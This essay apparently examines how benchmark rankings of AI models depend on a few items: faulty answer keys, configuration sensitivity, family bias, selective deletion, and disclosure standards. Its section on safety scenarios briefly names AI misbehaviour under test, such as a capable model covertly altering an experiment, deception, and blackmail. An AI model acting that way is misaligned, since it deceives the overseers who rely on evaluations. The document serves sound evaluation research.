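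Pooling also requires that the benchmarks have something in common, and safety benchmarks may not. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how well the four rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.10, while random rankings would average 0.25. This implies a slightly negative average correlation of about −0.2, although with four benchmarks that could easily be chance. Whether further training seems to make a model more or less harmful can also depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), training Llama-8B further on school maths problems made it less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. If safety benchmarks share so little, M is close to zero and no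 realistic number of them will produce a reliable overall ranking. Evaluators would then do better to report each benchmark separately and say which kind of harm it covers.

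## What influential items turn out to be, and what to do with them

Some influential items are faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong. Others give different results under a different test set-up, or suit one developer's models better than another's. Many are good questions that separate the models well. Evaluators can't tell from an influence score which kind of item they have, so someone has to read the items before deciding what to do with them.

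### Faulty items

GSM8K is a suite of school maths problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on it before revision and second after. One question asks for the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Reviewers read the first 100 questions and judged about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of faulty grading. When a grader rejects correct answers over their format, a single formatting habit can make a model fail many items at once.

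Truong and colleagues use the pattern of passes and fails to look for faulty items. They start from the assumption, implicit in reporting an average, that the total score captures everything relevant about a model's ability. They show that the probability of passing an item must then follow the Rasch model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula behind Chatbot Arena's ratings with the item's difficulty in place of the second competitor's score. A more able model is then more likely to pass every item, so results on any two items should be positively correlated. An item is suspect if the models that pass it tend to do worse on the others. A wrong answer key produces this pattern because models that give the right answer are marked wrong.

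Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine suites, and experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the suite where it worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, or 84%. (Stanford News' *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* gives 84% as the figure for all nine suites.) The method needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, so a developer comparing three of its own models can't use it.

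One of the nine suites, AIR-Bench, tests safety. Some of its 5,693 prompts are in heavy slang. One asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman, and is meant to test whether a model will produce a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. On another item, the grader passed any answer that mentioned consulting a professional.

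The method's assumption is doubtful for some safety suites, though. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard reward opposite habits, so sound items could be negatively correlated in a suite that mixed items like theirs. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when items test different abilities.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply a related method to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, answered by 114 models. For each question, they fit two curves that relate a model's ability to its chance of matching the answer key. For very strong models, one curve must approach 100% and the other must approach zero. They flag the question if the second curve fits better. GPT-5.4 then judged the answer keys, drawing on the arguments of several strong models. It found 81% of the 874 flagged questions mislabelled or debatable, compared with 3% of the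 rest. Both the flagging and the judging relied on strong models, so the 81% may be somewhat too high.

Besides adding noise, faulty items can raise the score of a model that has learned the wrong answers in the key. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference questions, while similar models agreed on 38%. Land and Bikel think it may have trained on data that overlaps with these benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

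Faulty items particularly affect comparisons between leading models, because these models pass most of the sound items and differ mainly on the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the suite's 500 software tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole suite. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

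A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which suggests that it had seen the answer in training. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the suite, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the suite's 731 tasks are broken too. The best score on the suite was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least a tenth of the tasks even though they were broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and looking only at failures would miss these.

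### Items that depend on the set-up

FrontierMath is a suite of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run. ChatGPT Agent was also the only model that could search the web. The 14 problems may be sound, but a lead that depends on them may come from access to search rather than from better maths.

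*There Is No Neutral Harness* tests this kind of dependence by giving 12 freely downloadable models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. Of these, 24 combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats. In the other two, the software took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of reading a written answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration.

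The paper calls an item "config-fragile" for a model if the model gets it right in some configurations and wrong in others. Its main finding is that such items account for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models. On the items that both models in a pair answered consistently, five of the 11 pairs had identical results and four differed on one item.

This is less striking than it sounds, because almost every item is fragile by this definition. Only 72 to 336 items were stable for both models in a pair, or about 4% of the suite on average. The other 96% accounted for about 96% of the gap. If the items are pooled over all pairs, fragile items account for 99.7% of the gap, somewhat more than their share of the items. A stable item separates two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26, which we would hardly expect of close neighbours.

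The changes in ranking are better evidence. On average, a configuration reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs relative to the reference configuration. Changing the option labels from letters to digits moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders. Each of these models usually led by about 100 items or more when it came first, so the label change affected a large part of the suite at once.

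Deleting every config-fragile item would leave an evaluator with almost nothing, and the remaining items would be too easy or too hard to separate the models. It makes more sense to run several reasonable configurations and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. If it doesn't, the evaluator can still make a claim about the configuration that matches the intended use. These results come from multiple-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the swings may be smaller or larger in other kinds of test.

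### Items that favour one model family

Designers of school exams have long worried about differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group of pupils than for another group of equal ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it in language models, using five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) as the groups.

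They split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two equal groups. Using the first group's models, they estimated how much each item favoured a model family after allowing for differences in ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, weighted to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and used them to score the second group's models. They then swapped the groups and repeated the process.

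Zheng and Yang tested whether near-tied models, those with original scores within one percentage point of each other, would change order. Any half of a suite will reverse some near ties, so they also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty. The table shows the share of near-tied pairs that changed order. The "neutral half" is the half of the items with the smallest family differences.

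| Suite | Different families, neutral half | Different families, random half | Same family, neutral half | Same family, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 33.2% | 23.0% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | 30.9% | 31.7% |

On the first four suites, the neutral half reversed far more near ties between families than a random half did. On MMLU-Pro, the original order predicted the new one barely better than chance. WinoGrande shows no such effect. Its near ties were already unstable under random selection, probably because it has only 1,267 items, thousands fewer than the others.

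The overall rankings hardly changed. Their correlation with the originals was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5 to 4.2% of model pairs from different families changed order. Readers can ignore the problem if they only want to know roughly where a model stands, but not if they want to know which of two close models is better.

Part of the effect is unrelated to families, since near ties within a family also reversed about 10 points more often than under random selection. The size of the effect also depends on how Zheng and Yang adjust for ability. With a different method, the excess on MMLU fell from 24.4 points to 9.2, although all four suites still showed an excess. No family gained on every suite, and an analysis of 250 pairs of items found no type of content that explained the differences.

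Zheng and Yang say that their results don't justify removing items, which seems right. A model family may do better on some items because its developer trained it well for that work. In a safety suite, if one developer has taught its models to refuse a certain kind of request, its models will rightly score higher on those items.

### Sound items, and benchmarks that keep only the best of them

On a good hard item, weak models do little better than guessing and strong ones nearly always succeed. Such an item will often be influential because it separates weak models from strong ones. In the earlier 200-item example, the whole comparison depends on 24 discordant items, which are legitimate evidence if they are sound.

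It can still be worth checking how a model passed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in the suite's hardest tier that no model had solved before. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The tier had 48 problems at the time, so this one was worth about 2 percentage points.

Large suites are expensive to run, so several research groups have proposed shortened versions that keep only the most informative items. Around 100 well-chosen items can closely reproduce the full suite's scores and rankings. Selection can even improve a suite, because weaker models tend to outscore stronger ones on items with wrong answer keys, and selection removes items that show this pattern.

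Shortening a benchmark gives each remaining item more weight, and the most informative items are also more sensitive to the set-up. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, the 100 items that best separated the models were config-fragile for an average of 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the whole suite. The two properties had a modest correlation of 0.28. Some correlation is inevitable, because an item that every model always passes can't separate models or be config-fragile.

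Choosing the "best" 100 items can also be partly arbitrary. With only 12 models to compare, many items had exactly the same score for how well they separated models. Only 36 items scored above the cutoff, and 102 were tied on it for the remaining 64 places, so two evaluators could follow the same rule and end up with quite different tests.

Shortening a benchmark is most likely to change the ranking of models whose scores are nearly tied. In Zheng and Yang's data, scoring models on a random half of the items reversed between 11% and 35% of the near-tied pairs from different families, and a shortened benchmark usually keeps much less than half. A close result on a shortened benchmark is therefore a reason to run the full suite.

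Safety suites face a further problem if evaluators save money by permanently dropping the items that every model passes, because they will never find out if a new model starts failing them. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions on which all the text-generating models gave the same answer, because these questions contained no information about ability. Every model got most of them right, and a large share were safety questions.

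### How deleting items can choose the winner

Suppose models A and B take a 200-item test. A passes 21 items that B fails, and B passes 19 that A fails, so A leads by two items. If 30% of the items have a real fault, as in SWE-Bench Pro, about six of the items that only A passed will be faulty, and so will about six of those that only B passed.

A leads B 21 to 19, and six of each side's wins come from faulty items. If an evaluator inspects only A's wins and deletes the faulty items, B leads 19 to 15. If the evaluator inspects only B's wins, A leads 21 to 13. Deleting all twelve faulty items leaves A ahead by two, as before. Each deletion is justified on its own, but the winner depends on which side's wins the evaluator inspects.

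Statistical significance is just as easy to manipulate. In the earlier example, A wins the discordant items by 18 to 6, with a p-value of 0.023. If 30% of the items on each side are faulty, about five of A's wins and two of B's come from faulty items. Deleting only A's five raises the p-value to 0.17, deleting only B's two lowers it to 0.004, and deleting all seven raises it to 0.049.

This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for mistakes in a result that surprises them, and with a list of influential items they may check only the items behind the current result. Those items may also look odd for reasons unrelated to any fault, as the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena did. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a mild version of this problem. It covered tasks that o3 often failed, so repairing only those tasks would tend to help o3 more than a model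 with different failures.

Evaluators should set the rule for calling an item faulty before anyone sees which model the rule helps. The rule should list the acceptable grounds, such as a wrong answer key, two defensible answers, missing information, or a grader that rejects correct answers, and none of them should depend on the scores. It should also specify which items reviewers will read. If they can't read the whole suite, they can read the influential items on both sides of the comparison together with a random sample of the others, without knowing which are which.

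Reviewers shouldn't see the models' results until they have judged the item. OpenAI came close to this in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis or a model's attempt. Evaluators can use statistical flags to choose which items to read first, but they shouldn't delete an item because of a flag alone. Land and Bikel call their flagged items a review queue for this reason.

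Repairing a faulty item is usually better than deleting it. If a grader rejects a correct answer because it is written as "$7.00", fixing the grader and regrading every model keeps the item in the test. Correcting a wrong answer key can change a comparison between models more than deleting the item would, but the correction applies regardless of which model benefits.

Epoch AI's overhaul of FrontierMath is a good example of how to do this in public. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow a full human review. The new version came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog shows that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed only 12, and the old version is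 still available. The AI news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from backlist, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

That last result is reassuring about FrontierMath's rankings, but nobody could have known it in advance. The GSM8K revision moved one model almost from the bottom to the top of the ranking. And even if correcting a benchmark leaves the ranking unchanged, the higher scores can put a model over a threshold.

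When the decisive items are sound, the evaluator should keep them and narrow the claim. If a model leads only because of optimisation tasks, the evaluator can conclude that it is better at optimisation tasks, but not that it is better at research. If two models swap ranks whenever the mix of items changes slightly, the suite can't distinguish between them.

### When the decisive item is a failure

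In safety testing, the most influential scenario may be the most valuable one. If a model misbehaves in only one of 40 scenarios, deleting that one would hide the kind of failure evaluators run these tests to find, since a single scenario can prove that a model is capable of a behavior.

Methods for finding faulty items could easily flag a scenario like this, because they treat an item as suspect when models that do well elsewhere fail it. A wrong answer key produces that pattern, but so can misbehaviour that takes skill. A weaker model may be unable to alter an experiment without being noticed, for example, so only the most capable models would fail. Land and Bikel accept that response patterns alone can't distinguish a wrong key from a case where strong models really go wrong together. The AIR-Bench item about the "bird" and a scenario that exposes real deception could produce the same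 statistics, and someone would have to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

Developers often test their own models and would prefer a clean result, so they have a reason to find fault with a scenario that their model failed. Reviewers can check for this bias by asking whether they would have removed the scenario if the model had behaved well in it. They might have if the instructions contradict each other or the judge mistook a harmless action for a harmful one, but not if the only complaint is that the scenario is unusual or accounts for most of the misbehaviour.

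Evaluators who still doubt the result can test the model on new versions of the scenario with different wording, characters and settings. If the misbehaviour recurs, it didn't depend on the original prompt's details. If it disappears, they can restore the original details one at a time to find which of them triggers it.

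## What an evaluation report should disclose

If a report gives only total scores, readers can't check whether its conclusion depends on a few items. To let them check, evaluators could disclose the result for every item, the number of independent groups, the leave-one-out range, the reversal count with a description of the decisive items, and the rules for excluding items. They could also limit their claim to what the evidence supports. Most of this takes little work once the scores exist.

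### Item results and independent groups

The most useful disclosure is a file of item-level results, with one row for each model, item and run. Each row should give the score, the item's scenario or source, and the reason for any exclusion. For the earlier 200-item example, the file would have 400 rows. Anyone with the file can find the discordant items and run every removal analysis themselves.

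Confidence intervals for each model can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant, so they can't replace the counts of discordant items. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, proposes that almost every evaluation include such intervals. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and their overlapping intervals may leave no reason to believe that one is better. That conclusion is right, because a four-question lead can't be significant under McNemar's exact test. In the 200-item example, A's interval (69% to 81%) also overlaps B's (63% to 75%), but A's lead is significant because A got 18 of the 24 discordant items right.

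Evaluators who have analysed their results properly will already have a file of item-level scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free software package that takes a spreadsheet with one row per item, model and score. Four lines of code produce intervals for the differences between models and show which are statistically tied. The main drawbacks of publishing the file are that questions may leak into training data and that some content is dangerous.

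An evaluation report should state how many independent groups its items form, which takes only one sentence. Suppose 200 items are 25 runs of each of 8 scenarios. Model A passes 14 more runs than model B in one scenario, and B passes 2 more than A across the other seven. A leads by 12 runs overall, but B would lead without that one scenario. Readers would see this at once if the report gave both models' scores for each scenario, but not if they knew only that there were 200 results. Evaluators should also report clustered standard errors when items come in groups.

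### The leave-one-out range and the reversal count

A computer can calculate a leave-one-out range for a simple average in seconds. The range is hardly worth reporting for pass/fail items, but it is useful for scenarios or subtests, where evaluators should name the one whose removal produces each end of the range. Oh notes that researchers who pool many studies in a meta-analysis already use leave-one-out methods to check whether a conclusion depends on a single study.

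For plain accuracy, the reversal count can be calculated without a search, because it is the number of items separating the two models plus one. Ratings and fitted curves need a search, and unless that search was exhaustive, the evaluator should give the result as an upper bound, such as "at most 29 votes". The report also has to specify whether removing those items reverses the order of the models or only makes the lead statistically insignificant.

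Describing the decisive items takes the most work, because someone has to read them. At ten minutes each, the 24 discordant items would take four hours, and transcripts of long agent tasks would take far longer. But readers can learn things from the description that they can't learn from numbers, such as whether the items are faulty and what kind of ability or behaviour they test. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.6 by naming the RE-Bench tasks.

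### Exclusion rules and the wording of the claim

Evaluators should publish their rules for excluding items with a date, so that readers can check that the rules came before the scores. If evaluators later find a fault that the rules don't cover, they can report the result with and without the affected items.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who refine prompts or scoring as they go record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same log could cover exclusions.

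Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A report should print something closer to that longer, more careful explanation. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking two questions from university journal clubs: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support? In the ten-scenario example, the measurement supports "A misbehaved more often than B in these ten scenarios, because of one of them", but not "A is less safe than B".

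### A model disclosure

For the 200-item example, a full disclosure could read as follows. The medical questions and the reviewers are invented.

> On 200 separately written items, model A passed 150 and model B passed 138, a lead of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7). There were 18 items that only A passed, 11 of them medical questions, and 6 that only B passed (exact McNemar test, p = 0.023). Leaving out one item at a time gives leads from 5.5 to 6.5 points. Deleting two of the 18 items that only A passed makes the lead statistically insignificant, and deleting 13 of them puts B ahead. We fixed our exclusion rules before scoring and excluded nothing. Two reviewers who hadn't seen the results found no faults in the 24 items on which the models differed or in 24 others. We conclude that A does better than B on this mix of items, but we haven't tested whether it would on a mix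 with fewer medical questions.

The third sentence adds the least. The items are pass/fail and count equally, so a careful reader could derive it from the first two. If the items came from scenarios, the evaluators would replace "200 separately written items" with the number of scenarios and give the leave-one-out range for scenarios instead of items.

### What existing standards require

Existing guidance for AI evaluations covers uncertainty and methods better than it covers dependence on particular items. The closest match for safety is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist includes:

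- the number of items, with one example item and response
- a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- results under alternative testing conditions
- the results that would show the developer's conclusion to be false, and whether the developer registered them in advance

These are valuable, and the last one would make it harder to move a threshold after seeing the scores. But the checklist has no entry for item-level results, clustered errors or a removal analysis. The entry on alternative conditions concerns how evaluators run the test, so a developer can satisfy it without leaving out any items. Someone could fill in the checklist for the ten-scenario example, with 100 runs per scenario and the usual standard error, and readers still wouldn't learn that one scenario produced all of model A's misbehaviour.

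The first of two relevant publications from NIST, the US standards agency, is AI 800-2. NIST announced a draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require any of the three disclosures missing from STREAM's checklist.

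The second publication, AI 800-3, is a statistical report, so it doesn't require anything either, but its method accounts for grouping. NIST's *New Report* explains that the method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the first, which uses simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The reverse was true on the second, which asks whether arguments are valid. Adding questions would therefore help relatively more on the first task, and adding runs would help relatively more on the second. The method also estimates how hard each question is, which can help identify faulty ones. NIST argues that evaluators should disclose the statistical assumptions behind their results, and they could start by stating which items they treated as independent.

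NIST has since turned to studies of "uplift", which measure how much AI helps people carry out a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft in late November ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). The International Network's guide covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, so it doesn't help with the scenario suites where the problem is worst.

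REFORMS is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their research. In AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, its creators describe a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, a result they found to be bogus. REFORMS covers data, code and uncertainty, but it doesn't specifically require a removal analysis or item-by-item results for two competing models. Oh criticizes such checklists for emphasizing whether others can reproduce a result more than whether the comparison between models is sound. Reproducibility alone is not enough here because a ranking may be reproducible even if it depends on one subtest.

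Medicine has gone furthest in requiring such disclosures. Under CONSORT 2025, the current version of the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, researchers have to state where and how others can get anonymised data on individual patients, the counterpart of item-level results. They also have to report any sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main analysis under different assumptions, and distinguish those planned in advance from those added later. They don't have to release the data or rerun the analysis with patients removed one at a time. For trials that assign whole groups to treatments, such as villages or hospitals, a CONSORT extension calls for a measure of how alike people in the same group are. This measure is the ρ in the design effect, and AI evaluators could report it for their scenarios.

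Oh presents CONSORT as a model because it improved medical practice by making researchers report their existing experiments honestly, without requiring new ones. Oh also points to GRADE, a medical framework for rating the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. An AI developer could likewise say that the evidence for a threshold judgement is weak and still decide to add safeguards.

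### What the law requires

The laws on frontier AI developers are less specific than these standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. California also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they deploy a new frontier model. These duties do not specify how developers must analyse test scores, and a summary can comply without mentioning individual test items.

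The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Its appendix on model evaluations requires them to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network's guide notes. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions. A regulator could reasonably argue that a misbehaviour rate from a single scenario lacks it, and a leave-one-out analysis would be good evidence either way. But a general requirement for validity does not oblige evaluators to run that analysis.

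### What evaluators publish now

Large public files of item-level results already exist. One is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a table showing which of 180 models passed each of 21,905 items, with some combinations missing. The results come from HELM, Stanford's long-running project for testing language models, and cover about a dozen benchmarks, including GSM8K and the safety suite AIR-Bench. Anyone can download the file and run the kind of search for faulty items that Truong and colleagues carried out. However, its five highest-scoring models all date from 2024, so it is no help with a current release decision.

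Nguyen and Fithian and, separately, ErnestScribbler were able to re-analyze METR's results because METR made its code and data public. We think this is the best argument for releasing data, because METR's claim of exponential growth is more credible after outsiders have tried to refute it.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers' own reports often omit basic details about their methods. Some recent reports disclose more about small test suites. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 names its six research tasks, and the summer 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues gives a count for each model in three of its scenarios. Publishing results by scenario is a sensible minimum for any misbehaviour rate, since it adds only a short table.

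### Published items can leak into training data

Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores then no longer measure how a model handles new questions. ISED considers this hard to prevent. A distinctive marker in published test data can help evaluators detect such training but doesn't prevent it. Publishing only some of the items doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can use those to generate similar questions and train on them. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to hold back a large proportion of a test suite to reduce the risk substantially.

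Readers can check the discordant split, the clustered error and the reversal count without the text of the questions. An evaluator can therefore publish "item 117, scenario 4, A passed, B failed" and keep the question secret. The item codes should be in random order, so that nobody can match them to a known list of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* already publishes the scores of 26 subjects under codes, though it doesn't release individual answers. A safety evaluation would instead name the models and put the codes on the items.

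Readers can't tell from coded results whether the decisive items are any good, so a third party would have to read those items. Alternatively, an outside body could hold the questions from the start. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has set up a voluntary programme in which models process "blind" data that isn't meant for training. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. That work is very different from testing for blackmail, but the arrangement could work for other subjects.

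ISED also suggests comparing scores on held-back items with scores on published ones, to detect whether a model has seen the published ones. This works best if evaluators choose the public items at random. Otherwise the two sets may require different abilities, as METR's public and private tasks did.

### Hazardous items have to stay private

Some test items would help people do harm if published. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sorts the details of biological evaluations into three tiers. Methods of analysis, high-level findings and limitations are normally public. Detailed results go to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets go only to a few recipients. A detail's tier can change depending on the evaluation's result.

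Most of the six disclosures fit the public tier. Knowing that a conclusion rests on three of 60 items, or that those three concern laboratory troubleshooting, would not help anyone build a weapon. The item-level file is riskier to publish because it reveals vulnerabilities if readers can identify the attacks that worked. Coding the items reduces that risk too.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give any details that can't be made public to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. To be useful here, the statement should say that the reviewer received the item-level results, recalculated the leave-one-out range and reversal count, and read the decisive items.

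Reviewers sometimes have only the report to work from, and they can then recalculate a result only if the report includes item-level scores. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

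Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has also published reports independently of the developers. Such reviewers could run every check that the public can't. But a few reviewers will still miss things that a larger crowd would find, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for fuller public reporting for this reason. Ghosh (2026) also points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise.

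### A required number can become a ritual or a target

If every report had to include a reversal count, many evaluators would add it without thinking about it. Medical research has had a similar problem with the fragility index, which researchers have calculated for many trials without agreeing on which values should cause concern.

Evaluators could also inflate the reversal count by duplicating items. If they added a lightly reworded copy of every item in the 200-item example, and both models got the same marks on the copies, A would lead by 24 items out of 400. The reversal count would rise from 13 to 25 and the p-value would fall from 0.023 to 0.0007, although the copies would add no new information about the models. Only the number of independent groups, still 200, would reveal the duplication.

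ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules encourage gaming, and we think this is true of any pass mark. Requiring a result to survive the removal of 5% of its items would reward padding the test and reject some sound results with narrow margins. The objection is much weaker against a requirement to disclose data. Reporting ten scenario scores can't easily become an empty formality, because the scores are the results themselves and readers can choose which analysis to run on them.

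Oh argues that researchers have known about fragile rankings for years and that little has changed, because authors who hedge are at a disadvantage against authors who don't. Requiring disclosure from everyone removes that disadvantage. If journals, regulators or buyers will insist on only two things, we would pick item-level results, with codes or a third-party check where necessary, and dated exclusion rules. Outsiders can calculate most of the rest from the results, but they can't reconstruct what the evaluators had decided before they saw the scores.
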